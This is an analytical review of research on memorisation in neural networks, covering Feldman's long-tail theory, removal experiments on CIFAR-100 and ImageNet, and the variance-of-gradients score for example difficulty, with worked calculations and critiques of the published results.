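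About 27% of the 684 singletons are atypical, so $\tau_1$ is about $0.27 \times 1/1{,}000$, or 0.00027. If there are two equally likely labels, an algorithm that guesses on all the singletons gets about 342 of them wrong, which adds $342 \times 0.00027$, or 9.2 percentage points, to its error. The best possible error is about 34%. If the algorithm could identify the one-in-a-million subpopulations, it could ignore their 500 singletons and add less than 0.1 percentage points to its error. Without that information, it has to fit those 500 useless labels to benefit from the other 184.

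The full theorem has a coefficient $\tau_\ell$ for subpopulations that appear $\ell$ times. In this example, $\tau_2$ is almost four times $\tau_1$, because nearly all subpopulations that appear twice are atypical.

For a Zipf distribution with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, Feldman calculates that $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$ and that about 17% of the examples are singletons. In a problem with ten classes, an algorithm that does not fit the singletons has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15%.

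Feldman also proves that ignoring singletons, even a large number of them, has a negligible effect on accuracy if the prior has no frequencies near $1/n$, only much lower and much higher ones, since nearly all the singletons are then outliers. The effect also depends on the amount of data. With 5,000 subpopulations, ten classes and memorisation scores capped at 0.5, he estimates that accuracy falls by about 1.5 points for 50,000 examples and 3.5 points for 10,000. A group that supplies a fifth as much data would therefore lose more than twice as much accuracy from such a cap. Privacy-protecting training and compression can both act as a cap of this kind.

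### When the label may be wrong

The basic model assumes correct labels. To allow for errors, Feldman multiplies the cost of each unfitted singleton by a confidence margin,

$$\max\Big\{0,\ \Pr[\text{the recorded label is true}] - \max_{y \ne y_i}\Pr[y \text{ is true}]\Big\},$$

where both probabilities take the whole dataset into account. (His paper prints "min" for the outer "max", which would make the bound useless.) If one label in ten is replaced by a random one and all labels are equally likely beforehand, the margin for a singleton is 0.9. Ignoring singletons then costs 90% of what it would cost with perfect labels. Some of the fitted labels will be wrong, but a singleton's recorded label is the only evidence about its subpopulation, and it is right more than nine times in ten.

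This argument does not cover every mislabelled example. If the aeroplane filed under "bird" is an ordinary side view, and the dataset has hundreds of similar pictures labelled "aeroplane", those pictures show that the label is wrong. Memorising "bird" is then unnecessary and can do harm. The theory justifies memorising a wrong label only when there are few similar examples, yet networks also fit wrong labels when there are many. Feldman's explanation is that benchmark datasets contain few errors, mostly on atypical examples, so people have tuned their training methods to memorise aggressively. This is plausible, but his theorem does not establish what errors datasets contain or how people tune their methods.

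### From points to photographs

In the basic model, fitting a training example is the same as labelling its subpopulation correctly. These differ for photographs, because two photographs almost never have exactly the same pixels. Feldman notes that changing a trained network's answers on only its training photographs would make its training accuracy collapse but barely affect its test accuracy.

The bound therefore also needs what Feldman calls coupling, which means that the network's answer on a training picture resembles its answers on other pictures from the same subpopulation. The strength of the coupling, a number from 0 to 1, multiplies $\tau_1$. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example has full coupling if the subpopulations form tight, well-separated clusters. Feldman proves that certain linear classifiers also have strong coupling when the data have many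 dimensions and the subpopulations are nearly uncorrelated. He argues for coupling in deep networks only by analogy with these two cases.

A network must memorise a label to fit it if the other examples do not reveal it, so the bound also applies to the harm done by limiting memorisation. The definition of the score also implies that its average over a dataset equals, in expectation, the gap between test error and training error. A network that fits all of the CIFAR-100 training set and classifies 76% of new images correctly should therefore have an average score of about 0.24.

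The theorem describes an average over hypothetical datasets with random frequencies, so nobody can check it directly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far proofs that memorisation is necessary apply to more typical datasets. Coupling is easier to test because, if it holds, training without a memorised picture should reduce accuracy on similar test pictures.

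### Removing the memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang first removed all the memorised examples together. About 32% of ImageNet's training images, or roughly 410,000, have memorisation scores of at least 0.3. New networks trained without them lost about 3.4 percentage points of test accuracy, while networks trained without an equal number of randomly chosen images lost about 2.6. If the memorised images had been useless, removing them should have lowered accuracy less than removing a random set, which must contain some useful images. Feldman and Zhang suggest that removing the random images did less harm because most of them were easy and added nothing.

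The difference of 0.8 points is small for 410,000 images, and it is based on five training runs. But the memorised images include mislabelled ones, whose removal should help, so the difference probably understates the value of the atypical images.

Feldman and Zhang looked for the mechanism by searching for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class. The training image needed a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

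| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in the pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such influence | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the test images in these pairs depend strongly on a single training image. This is expected of singletons, which are also the hardest examples to distinguish from errors. MNIST has few pairs because its digits vary little and it has thousands of examples of each.

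Feldman and Zhang then trained 100 new networks on the full CIFAR-100 training set and 100 without the training images in the pairs, which made up at most 1,015 of the 50,000. Average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52% without them. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Almost all the benefit of the removed images therefore went to the test images that the influence estimates had paired with them, which is the best evidence for coupling in deep networks.

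Feldman and Zhang found only 1,641 pairs in ImageNet, compared with some 410,000 memorised images, so their result does not show that most memorisation is useful. The number of pairs is low partly because the test set is small. A subpopulation with a frequency of $1/n$ has on average only about 0.04 images in ImageNet's test set of 50,000. But if every memorised image came from its own subpopulation of that frequency, about 16,000 test images would still have a partner, roughly ten times as many as Feldman and Zhang found. Some of the shortfall must come from influences too weak to reach the threshold and some from memorised images that are useless, but the counts do not show how much comes from each.

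### Near-duplicates

Feldman and Zhang inspected the pairs and found that influences above 0.4 almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. CIFAR-100 has many such pairs because its creators collected similar pictures, some of which ended up in the training set and others in the test set.

A reviewer of Feldman and Zhang's paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, thought this could undermine the whole case. The reviewer argued that an image from the long tail should hardly ever have a match in the test set. The theory might seem to work only because the training and test sets contained copies of the same images, and it would then matter much less for datasets without such duplicates.

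The argument about matches holds for any one rare subpopulation, but a 0.04 chance of a match in each still produces thousands of matches across hundreds of thousands of subpopulations. The objection about copies is harder to dismiss. Feldman and Zhang report that more than 80% of the influences they found are below 0.4, and that these pairs look very similar but mostly do not come from the same set of photographs. That leaves hundreds of pairs in CIFAR-100 that are not simply copies. But the removal experiment took out near-duplicates along with images that were only similar, so the drop from 72.14% to 45.38% is partly due to the near-duplicates, which gain the most from memorisation. The estimated benefit should be lower in a cleaner dataset.

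The reviewer also proposed a score for groups, which would compare networks trained with and without a whole set of similar examples. Common subpopulations could then score highly too, and memorisation would not be limited to the long tail. This seems to me a different question from whether a network memorises individual examples.

A network needs some examples of anything it is to recognise, so the group score would count ordinary learning as memorisation.

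### Does limiting memorisation cost accuracy?

In 2017, Arpit and colleagues reported experiments that seem to contradict the theory. With suitable regularisation, they made networks worse at fitting random labels while hardly reducing test accuracy on true labels, and concluded that learning does not require memorisation.

Feldman replies that the networks trained on true labels were still memorising. Almost all of them reached nearly perfect training accuracy, with test accuracy of at most 78%. By the rule about averages, that gap implies an average memorisation score of at least about 0.2. Only two of the regularisation methods left training accuracy noticeably short of perfect, at around 97%. They were also the only two with which networks that were worse at fitting random labels did worse on the test set. Feldman and Zhang add that Arpit and colleagues used "memorisation" to mean fitting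 an entire randomly labelled dataset, and that even their regularised networks fitted a significant share of the random labels. The reply is convincing on this point, because a network can lose the capacity to memorise 50,000 random labels and still be able to memorise the rare examples in a real dataset.

### Combining rare things

In Feldman's theory, a memorised example helps only with pictures from its own subpopulation. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) argue in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that it can also help with new combinations of features. They prove this for a linear model. Each example contains a few features from a long-tailed list, and the correct output is a weighted sum of those features. The model has more weights than training examples, and training finds the smallest weights that fit the data as well as possible.

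The proof works by elimination. Many training examples contain only common features, and together they determine the common weights. Most of the remaining examples contain one rare feature each, so subtracting the known contribution of the common features leaves the weight of the rare one. The model can then make predictions for examples with two rare features, even if those features never appeared together in training. If the training outputs contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$, a new example with $t$ rare features, each seen once, has an expected squared error of roughly $\sigma^2 t$.

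To test the idea on neural networks, Zhou and colleagues built examples from three pictures of handwritten digits and trained networks to predict their sum. They included ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten letters, among the training examples. Each character stood for a digit from 0 to 9 and appeared once. Every test example contained two of these characters, which never appeared together in training.

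| How the network handles the three pictures | Test loss without weight decay | Test loss with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, then adds the outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separately, then combines features in one layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separately, then combines features in two layers | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| All together from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Without weight decay, all the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. Strong weight decay raised the training loss only slightly, to between 0.02 and 0.05, but it multiplied the test loss of the networks that processed each picture separately by about 5 to 16. The network that mixed the pictures from the start failed with or without weight decay, so memorisation helped only designs that could reuse what they had memorised.

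The test used the same ten character images as the training set, so it measured whether networks could recombine memorised pictures, not whether they could recognise new drawings of the same characters. Weight decay also restrains everything else a network learns. Zhou and colleagues caution that their networks are small and that memorisation can harm composition when a rare feature is mislabelled or happens to coincide with something irrelevant.

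### Suppressing memorisation during training

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) describe a more targeted way to limit memorisation. They give each training image a second, random label that stays fixed throughout training. An extra layer, the random-label head, takes the network's final representation of the image and learns to predict this label. Because the label is unrelated to the image's content, the head can succeed only if the representation identifies individual images. On ImageNet, with 100,000 random labels, the head predicted about 70% of them correctly by the end of training.

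So far, the head only measures memorisation. To suppress it, Becker and colleagues add a penalty to the loss of the rest of the network. The penalty grows as the head becomes more confident in the correct random label. A strong enough penalty reduced the head's accuracy to chance.

The results differed between datasets. On ImageNet, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. The gain disappeared when Becker and colleagues reshuffled the random labels every epoch, so it was not a side effect of the penalty. On CIFAR-100, training accuracy stayed the same and test accuracy fell. Two quite different types of network showed this pattern, which suggests that the dataset was responsible. Near-duplicates explain part of the loss, since test accuracy fell less on a version of CIFAR-100 that replaces the duplicated test images with new ones.

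Becker and colleagues think that whether suppressing memorisation helps depends on the amount of data. With many examples, it pushes a network towards features that the whole class shares, but with few, the shared features may be accidents of the sample. Their ImageNet results support this, because the penalty improved test accuracy only when they trained on a large fraction of the dataset. If memorisation were simply harmful, the penalty should have helped most on small subsets, where the head detected more memorisation.

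These results bear only indirectly on Feldman's theory. The head's accuracy on individual CIFAR-100 images correlates at only 0.08 with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores. It measures whether the network can tell one image from another, while a memorisation score measures whether the network had to train on the image to label it correctly. On CIFAR-100 the penalty lowered the head's accuracy, but the average memorisation score must have risen, because training accuracy held steady while test accuracy fell. The penalty had removed information about individual images from the final representation without stopping the network from memorising their labels. It may have moved some of the memorisation to earlier layers, since in the ImageNet network a penalty on the last layer made the random labels easier to predict from several of them.

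On ImageNet the gap narrowed, so label memorisation decreased, and accuracy improved. This is consistent with Feldman's theorem, which predicts higher error only from leaving out rare examples whose labels are probably right. But it is evidence against the broader idea that networks fit almost every training example because fitting each one is useful.

The experiment that came closest to testing the long tail used ImageNet-LT, a subset of ImageNet with few training images for some classes but the full test set. Under the penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Larger classes improved only in some cases. Becker and colleagues used a penalty ten times as strong as the one that worked best on full ImageNet, so a milder one might have done less damage. The rare groups here are also whole classes, often with dozens of images each, whereas Feldman's argument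 is strongest for a subpopulation represented by a single image within a large class.

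## How the variance of gradients is computed

The variance of gradients (VoG) needs only a few checkpoints from one training run, whereas memorisation scores need thousands of runs. *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients* (Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker, 2020) bases VoG on the hypothesis that a network soon settles how it uses the pixels of an easy picture, but keeps changing how it uses those of a difficult one.

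### From pixels to one number

At each checkpoint, Agarwal and colleagues calculate the input gradient of the network's raw score for one label, before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers often display this gradient for a trained network as a heat map, called a saliency map, to explain a single prediction. VoG instead compares a picture's saliency maps from different checkpoints.

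Agarwal and colleagues average the gradient over the red, green and blue values of each pixel, so a 32 × 32 photograph gives 1,024 numbers instead of 3,072. Write $\theta_t$ for the weights at checkpoint $t$ and $x_{i,c}$ for the value of colour $c$ at pixel $i$. The averaged gradient is

$$g_{t,i} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\frac{\partial f_y(x;\theta_t)}{\partial x_{i,c}}.$$

This average can stay the same even when the gradients for individual colours change. If the gradient for red went from 0.3 to −0.3 while the gradient for blue went from −0.3 to 0.3, the network would have switched from favouring red to favouring blue at that pixel, but $g_{t,i}$ would not have changed.

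The next steps take the mean and the spread of each pixel's gradient over the $K$ checkpoints, then average the spread over all $N$ pixels:

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} g_{t,i}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}(g_{t,i}-\mu_i)^2}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i.$$

Because of the square root, $s_i$ is a standard deviation, despite the name of the method.

Raw scores $v$ differ between classes, so the last step compares each picture with others that have the same label. If $m_y$ and $\sigma_y$ are the mean and standard deviation of $v$ within class $y$, the normalised score is

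$$\mathrm{VoG} = \frac{v - m_y}{\sigma_y}.$$

A score of 2 means that the picture's raw score is two standard deviations above the average for its class.

### Two pixels and three checkpoints

This example of the calculation uses invented numbers for two photographs from the bird class. Each photograph has only two pixels, and each pair of numbers gives the gradients of the "bird" score with respect to those pixels.

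| | Small bird on a branch | Gull seen from below |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | (1.0, 0.2) | (0.2, −0.5) |
| Checkpoint 2 | (1.1, 0.2) | (1.4, 0.3) |
| Checkpoint 3 | (1.0, 0.2) | (−0.4, 0.8) |
| Mean for each pixel | (1.03, 0.20) | (0.40, 0.20) |
| Standard deviation for each pixel | (0.047, 0) | (0.748, 0.535) |
| Raw score | 0.024 | 0.642 |
| Normalised score | −1.84 | 2.28 |

For the gull's first pixel, the three gradients differ from their mean by −0.2, 1.0 and −0.8. Their squares add up to 1.68, a third of that is 0.56, and the square root of 0.56 is about 0.75. Brightening this pixel would have raised the "bird" score at the second checkpoint and lowered it at the third. The normalised scores use an assumed class mean of 0.30 and an assumed class standard deviation of 0.15.

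The small bird's gradient at the first pixel is large, about 1.0, but this does not raise its score because VoG measures only how much a gradient changes.

The code that Agarwal and colleagues released can also produce the absolute value of the normalised score. The two photographs would then score 1.84 and 2.28, so the most ordinary bird in the class could appear almost as unusual as the gull. Anyone who downloads precomputed scores should check which version they have.

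### Where the square root ends

The equation in the preprint by Agarwal and colleagues is harder to interpret than the version above, because the root sign appears to cover only the fraction $1/K$ and not the sum of squares. Taken literally, the equation gives $\sqrt{K}$ times the variance. *Human not in the loop* (2023), which uses VoG to grade the difficulty of elbow X-rays, repeats this formula. *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling* (Anand, Tan and Minakova, 2023) also puts the root on the number of checkpoints alone, but its pseudo-code computes a plain variance.

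The factor $\sqrt{K}$ does not affect the final scores, because it multiplies every raw score equally and normalisation removes it. The ranking can, however, depend on whether the method averages variances or standard deviations over the pixels. Suppose the two pixels of one photograph have standard deviations of 1.0 and 0, and those of another have 0.6 and 0.6. Averaging the standard deviations gives 0.5 and 0.6, so the second photograph ranks higher. Averaging the variances gives 0.5 and 0.36, so the first ranks higher. Averaging variances gives more weight to large changes in a few pixels, so two teams that both report "VoG" may have ranked the same photographs somewhat differently.

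### Which label to use

In Agarwal and colleagues' method, VoG can use the gradient of the score for either the true label or the predicted label. With the predicted label, it can also rank new, unlabelled photographs, and they report that this version still separates pictures with low error rates from those with high error rates.

The "true" label is the one recorded in the dataset, which may be wrong. For the aeroplane filed under "bird", the recorded label gives the gradient of the "bird" score. The predicted label might be "aeroplane" early in training and "bird" once the network has memorised the error. Using each checkpoint's own prediction would then compare the gradients of two different scores, and the switch would add to the variance. Using the final network's prediction at every checkpoint avoids this.

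### Which checkpoints, and how many

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Agarwal and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 350 epochs and computed the gradients every 10 epochs. For ImageNet, they saved 32 checkpoints of a ResNet-50. They report that the last three checkpoints are enough for a reliable ranking, because the relationship between VoG and test error looks much the same with three checkpoints as with all of them. That similarity does not establish that the same photographs rank highest, since two different orderings can have similar average errors in each tenth of the ranking.

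The last three checkpoints can be very close together. The ones that Agarwal and colleagues released for ImageNet come from steps 30,024, 31,275 and 32,000, where the run ended. With their batches of 1,024 images, an epoch takes about 1,251 steps, so the three checkpoints span about 1.6 epochs. (The paper equates 32,000 steps with approximately 90 epochs, but at this batch size it is about 26.) A score from these checkpoints measures how much the gradients still fluctuate at the end of training, but gives no information about how they changed earlier.

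*Human not in the loop* also uses three late checkpoints, chosen through experiments, from epochs 26, 28 and 30 of a 30-epoch run. Scores from the first few epochs behave quite differently from late ones, so a VoG score means little unless it is reported with the epochs of its checkpoints.

When the checkpoints come from the whole run, the learning rate affects what the score measures. In the CIFAR runs, the learning rate was 0.1 until epoch 150, 0.01 until epoch 250, and 0.001 after that. The weights move furthest when the learning rate is high, so the spread of the gradients over the whole run probably reflects the first 150 epochs more than the last 100.

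The formula also ignores the order of the checkpoints. A pixel whose gradient goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1 has the same standard deviation as one whose gradient goes from 0.5 to 0 to 1. VoG therefore can't distinguish a network that is steadily becoming more sensitive to a feature from one whose sensitivity keeps rising and falling.

### Normalising by class or by dataset

Normalising within each class lets us find the strangest bird and the strangest aeroplane, even if gradients for birds generally vary more. But it hides which classes are difficult as a whole. If the mean raw score in the gull's class were 0.60 instead of 0.30, with the same standard deviation, the gull's raw score of 0.642 would give a normalised score of only 0.28.

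Anand and colleagues compared class normalisation with normalisation over the whole dataset, in experiments that discarded low-scoring training examples. One experiment used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. With 45% of the data removed, test accuracy was 85.04% with class normalisation and 84.60% with dataset normalisation. The difference is not good evidence that either method is better, because the dataset normalisation result had an uncertainty of 1.5 points and the two versions used different rules for choosing what to discard.

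Their results for a voice assistant were clearer. They removed 52% of the training requests and measured how often the new models assigned a request to the wrong domain, such as music or shopping. Compared with a model trained on everything, the error rate rose by 6.04% with random removal, 5.48% with class normalisation and 2.94% with dataset normalisation. Dataset normalisation let them remove much more from some domains than from others, which helps if some domains contain more repetition. Both normalisations put the pictures within a single class in the same order, so either can be used to find the odd ones.

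### What it costs

Calculating the input gradient of one picture at one checkpoint takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. An epoch of training does the same for each picture and also calculates the gradients for the weights, so scoring a whole training set at one checkpoint takes at most about as much computation as one epoch. For the 350-epoch CIFAR runs, three checkpoints would add less than 1% to the computation, and all 35 would add at most about 10%. The method needs little computation even with many classes because it uses the gradient of only one score per picture. Gradients for all 1,000 ImageNet scores could take up to 1,000 backward passes per picture.

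By comparison, Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, and Agarwal and colleagues say that computing C-scores takes up to 20,000 networks per dataset. But VoG requires the intermediate checkpoints, so people who have only the finished network would have to train again to compute it.

### Why a linear classifier gives ties

Agarwal and colleagues expect the gradients of easy examples to vary less because the loss on these examples does not consistently dominate the training updates. This explanation concerns parameter gradients, but VoG uses input gradients, and its formula does not include the loss. Even a test photograph, which is never used in an update, has a VoG score. The formula measures only how much an example's input gradients vary over training, so whether the score tracks difficulty has to be tested empirically.

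A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

$$f_y(x) = w_y \cdot x + b_y, \qquad \nabla_x f_y(x) = w_y.$$

In a linear model, the gradient of a class's score with respect to the pixels is the list of weights for that class, whatever the picture. The gradient may change between checkpoints as training adjusts the weights, but it changes identically for every photograph labelled "bird". A small bird, a gull and an aeroplane mislabelled as a bird all get the same raw variance of gradients (VoG) score. The standard deviation within the class is then zero, so the normalised score is undefined. Any ranking by VoG must therefore come from the nonlinear parts of a network.

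*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument in an appendix and applies it to the experiment with which Agarwal and colleagues introduced the score. That experiment used two clusters of points in a plane and a network with ten hidden units. The points closest to the boundary between the classes had the highest VoG. But Agarwal and colleagues describe the network as linear, and George and colleagues say that it had no nonlinearities. If so, the raw scores should have been the same for every point in a class, whatever its distance from the boundary.

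A gradient taken after the softmax would produce such a pattern, and this is the version that George and colleagues use themselves. With two classes and a linear classifier, the gradient of the probability $p_y$ is

$$\nabla_x p_y = p_y(1-p_y)(w_y - w_{\text{other}}).$$

The factor $p_y(1-p_y)$ is 0.25 when the network gives each class a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 when it gives one class a probability of 0.99. Points near the boundary therefore have larger gradients, which can vary more. This breaks the ties, but it also makes the score depend partly on the network's confidence, which can be measured without calculating any gradients.

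### A small network with a bend in it

Most image classifiers get their nonlinearity from simple units. The common ReLU unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The following example is reasoning from the formula, not an experiment. Take a network with two pixels and the "bird" score

$$f(x) = \max(0, x_1) + 2\max(0, x_2 - b),$$

and suppose that training moves the threshold $b$ from 0.6 to 0.4 and back to 0.6. All three photographs below have a first pixel of 0.9.

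| Second pixel | Gradients at the three checkpoints | "Bird" scores | Raw VoG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0), (1, 2), (1, 0) | 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | (1, 2), (1, 2), (1, 2) | 1.5, 1.9, 1.5 | 0 |

Only the photograph whose second pixel is 0.5 has a positive VoG, because the moving threshold switches the second unit on and off for that photograph. The "bird" score of the photograph whose second pixel is 0.9 changes twice as much, but its VoG is zero because its gradient never changes. VoG measures changes in the network's sensitivity to the picture, which don't always accompany changes in its answer.

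A photograph can also get a high score without any unit switching. If the threshold stays at 0.3 and the weight of the second unit grows from 1 to 2 to 3, the photographs with 0.5 and 0.9 both have a raw score of 0.41, while the one with 0.1 stays at zero. In a network of this kind, photographs that activate the same units at every checkpoint always tie. Real networks have so many units that two photographs seldom activate all the same ones at every checkpoint, which is why their scores differ.

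The picture does not have to be close to the boundary between two classes in either case. If every other label scored −5 in this example, the network would be confident about "bird" for all three photographs, including the one with the high VoG. An unusual or mislabelled picture might well depend on units that are still changing late in training, but so might an ordinary picture near a threshold.

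### Other things called gradient variance

Two other quantities have almost the same name, and neither of them is a score for the input gradients of a single example.

In work on optimisation, "gradient variance" usually means the noise that comes from training on small batches. Each batch gives a slightly different parameter gradient $g_t$, even when the weights stay fixed. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) defines the variance as

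$$\sigma_t^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g_t - \mathbb{E}[g_t \mid \theta_t]\rVert_2^2 \,\big|\, \theta_t\big],$$

the average squared distance between a batch's gradient and the expected gradient at weights $\theta_t$. It compares different data at one moment, whereas VoG compares different moments for one picture. The paper assumes that individual gradients vary more within a group of hard examples than within a group of easy ones. That sounds like the hypothesis behind VoG, but it concerns how much the examples in a group disagree.

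Confusing the two kinds of gradient variance can reverse a conclusion. *Gradient Variance Reveals Failure Modes in Flow-Based Generative Models* (Reu, Dromigny and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn to turn random noise into images along straight paths. When the models were trained without added randomness, *low* gradient variance accompanied memorisation, and the models reproduced the arbitrary pairings of noise and image from their training data. This result concerns the variance of parameter gradients over random samples, so it does not contradict the claim that memorised examples tend to have high VoG.

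In reinforcement learning for language models, the relevant spread is between the rewards for several answers to one prompt. GRPO, a widely used method, samples a group of answers and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards, so this spread controls the size of the update. If each answer is either right or wrong, and right with probability $p$, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A group produces no update when its $G$ answers are all right or all wrong, which happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated training on 6,000 prompts with eight answers each, and the share of such groups followed this formula almost exactly. With eight answers, the probability is 43% at $p = 0.1$ and less than 1% at $p = 0.5$. The hardest prompts therefore have little spread, whereas VoG is supposed to be highest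 for the hardest examples.

### Text

Words can't change by small amounts as pixel values can, but a language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can. Anand and colleagues therefore take the gradient with respect to the embeddings. They used a small version of BERT, a language model, which they trained further to classify text. Each token's embedding has 512 numbers, so a sentence of 20 tokens has 10,240 gradient values at each checkpoint. They computed the variance of each value over ten checkpoints from one run and averaged these variances.

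Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet*, apply the same method to online posts. They saved a checkpoint after each of ten epochs, normalised the scores within each of the two classes, and averaged them over three training runs. Repeating the training triples the computation but makes each post's score depend less on random variation in a single run.

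The score means something different for text than for images. A photograph's pixels are the same at every checkpoint, but a sentence's embeddings are weights of the model, and training can change them. The gradient of a sentence may therefore vary because the later layers use the embeddings differently or because the embeddings themselves have changed. Freezing the embedding layer during training would remove the second source of variation, but would produce a slightly different model.

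## Which examples have a high variance of gradients

The VoG formula contains no measure of difficulty, so only experiments can show which examples score high. In Agarwal and colleagues' toy experiment, which used two clusters of points in a plane, the points nearest the class boundary scored highest.

The network made no errors on its test points, so "difficult" meant close to the boundary, not misclassified. The result is in doubt because Agarwal and colleagues describe the network as linear, and a linear network gives every point in a class the same raw score. The experiments on photographs used ordinary nonlinear networks, so they don't have this problem.

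### Pictures at the two ends of the ranking

Agarwal and colleagues looked at the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring pictures, both within single classes, such as magpies and pop bottles, and across the whole ImageNet test set. The low-scoring pictures tended to show one centred object against a plain, often white, background. The high-scoring ones had cluttered backgrounds that the object barely stood out from. Many were extreme close-ups, side profiles or shots from above, and in some the object was blurred or partly hidden. By this description, the gull seen from directly below would have a high VoG and the small bird on a lawn a low one.

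This account of how high-scoring and low-scoring pictures differ is plausible but informal. Agarwal and colleagues do not report how many pictures at either end are close-ups or have cluttered backgrounds, or any judgements from people who did not know the scores. The 50 ImageNet pictures are also only a thousandth of the test set.

The published version lists the true label, the network's predicted label and the score for each of those 50 pictures. The network mislabelled 15 of the 25 highest-scoring pictures and three of the 25 lowest-scoring, compared with 23% of the whole test set. Two of the three low-scoring errors were near-synonyms ("tub" for a bathtub and "cassette player" for a cassette), while the high-scoring errors included a bee labelled as a paintbrush and a monarch butterfly labelled as a fountain pen.

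The printed scores run from 0.0000 to 0.0006 for the 25 lowest pictures and from 5.5 to 6.2 for the 25 highest. The low end is doubtful, because scores normalised within each class average zero, so the lowest of 50,000 should be well below zero. The most likely explanation is that Agarwal and colleagues ranked the pictures by the *absolute value* of the normalised score, which their released code can produce. If the normalised scores were roughly normally distributed, about 24 of 50,000 absolute values would fall below 0.0006, almost exactly the number in the figure. Raw scores can't be negative either, but one that close to zero would require a gradient that hardly changed at any pixel.

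If this is right, the "lowest" pictures in that display have an average variance for their class, and the display leaves out the pictures with the least variance. The description of the high end would still be mostly correct, because a score of 6 is far more likely to be above the class average than below it.

### How often the network is wrong about them

To test VoG more systematically, Agarwal and colleagues sorted all the test images by VoG, split them into ten equal groups and calculated the network's error rate in each. The error rate rose with VoG on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and was highest in the top tenth on all three.

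The effect is modest. The vertical axes of the plots run from 10% to 20% for CIFAR-10, from 30% to 40% for CIFAR-100 and from 22% to 27% for ImageNet. The error rates of the top and bottom tenths of ImageNet therefore differ by only about five percentage points, and the network still labels nearly three quarters of the top tenth correctly. In the abstract, Agarwal and colleagues call high-scoring examples "far more difficult" for the network to learn, which fits the 25 most extreme pictures much better than the top tenth. They also describe the trend as more pronounced on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which is hard to reconcile with an ImageNet axis that spans half the range of the other two.

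The choice of checkpoints may be part of the reason. When Agarwal and colleagues used only the last three ImageNet checkpoints, the error axis ran from 15% to 27.5%, so late checkpoints seem to separate easy from hard images considerably better than the full set does. This may be because high VoG goes with low error in the first epochs, as they found, so a score over the whole run mixes two opposite patterns.

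The abstract also concludes from the same data that restricting the evaluation to the lowest-scoring test images improves the network's "generalization performance". This improves the result in the same way that dropping the hard questions from an exam raises the average mark, and the network is no better at labelling new photographs. The result would be useful in a system that can decline to answer, for example by passing high-scoring pictures to a person, but then the relevant figure is the number of errors avoided per picture passed on.

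Classes with a higher average VoG also tend to be harder for the network. Agarwal and colleagues compared each class's average score with the share of its test images that the network mislabelled, and found a correlation of 0.65 on CIFAR-10 and 0.59 on CIFAR-100. They must have averaged unnormalised scores, since normalisation would set every class's average to zero. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a standard 95% confidence interval for its correlation is wide, from about 0.03 to 0.91. The CIFAR-100 result is much better evidence because it covers a hundred classes, which narrows the interval to about 0.45 to 0.70. Even on CIFAR-100, differences in VoG account for only about a third of the variation in error between classes.

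### Wrong labels

We can expect mislabelled pictures to have high VoG scores. Suppose a network has learned that a region of possible pictures contains aeroplanes, but one picture in the middle of it is labelled "bird". To fit that label without changing its output for neighbouring pictures, the network's function needs a narrow spike, and George and colleagues explain that such a spike produces a large input gradient. VoG rises when the gradient changes during training, not merely when it is large. The gradient changes as the spike forms, and it may keep changing afterwards if the spike's height or position shifts.

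Agarwal and colleagues tested this by shuffling 20% of the labels in the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 training sets. They trained a new network until it fitted every label, including the shuffled ones, and compared the VoG of examples with shuffled and unshuffled labels. The first four rows of the table below are their results. The last two are calculated from those results, assuming the scores in each group follow a normal distribution.

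| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean VoG, 40,000 images with original labels | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Standard deviation | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Mean VoG, 10,000 images with shuffled labels | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Standard deviation | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Chance that a random shuffled image outscores a random original one | 60% | 63% |
| Shuffled images as a share of the top tenth | 45% | 53% |

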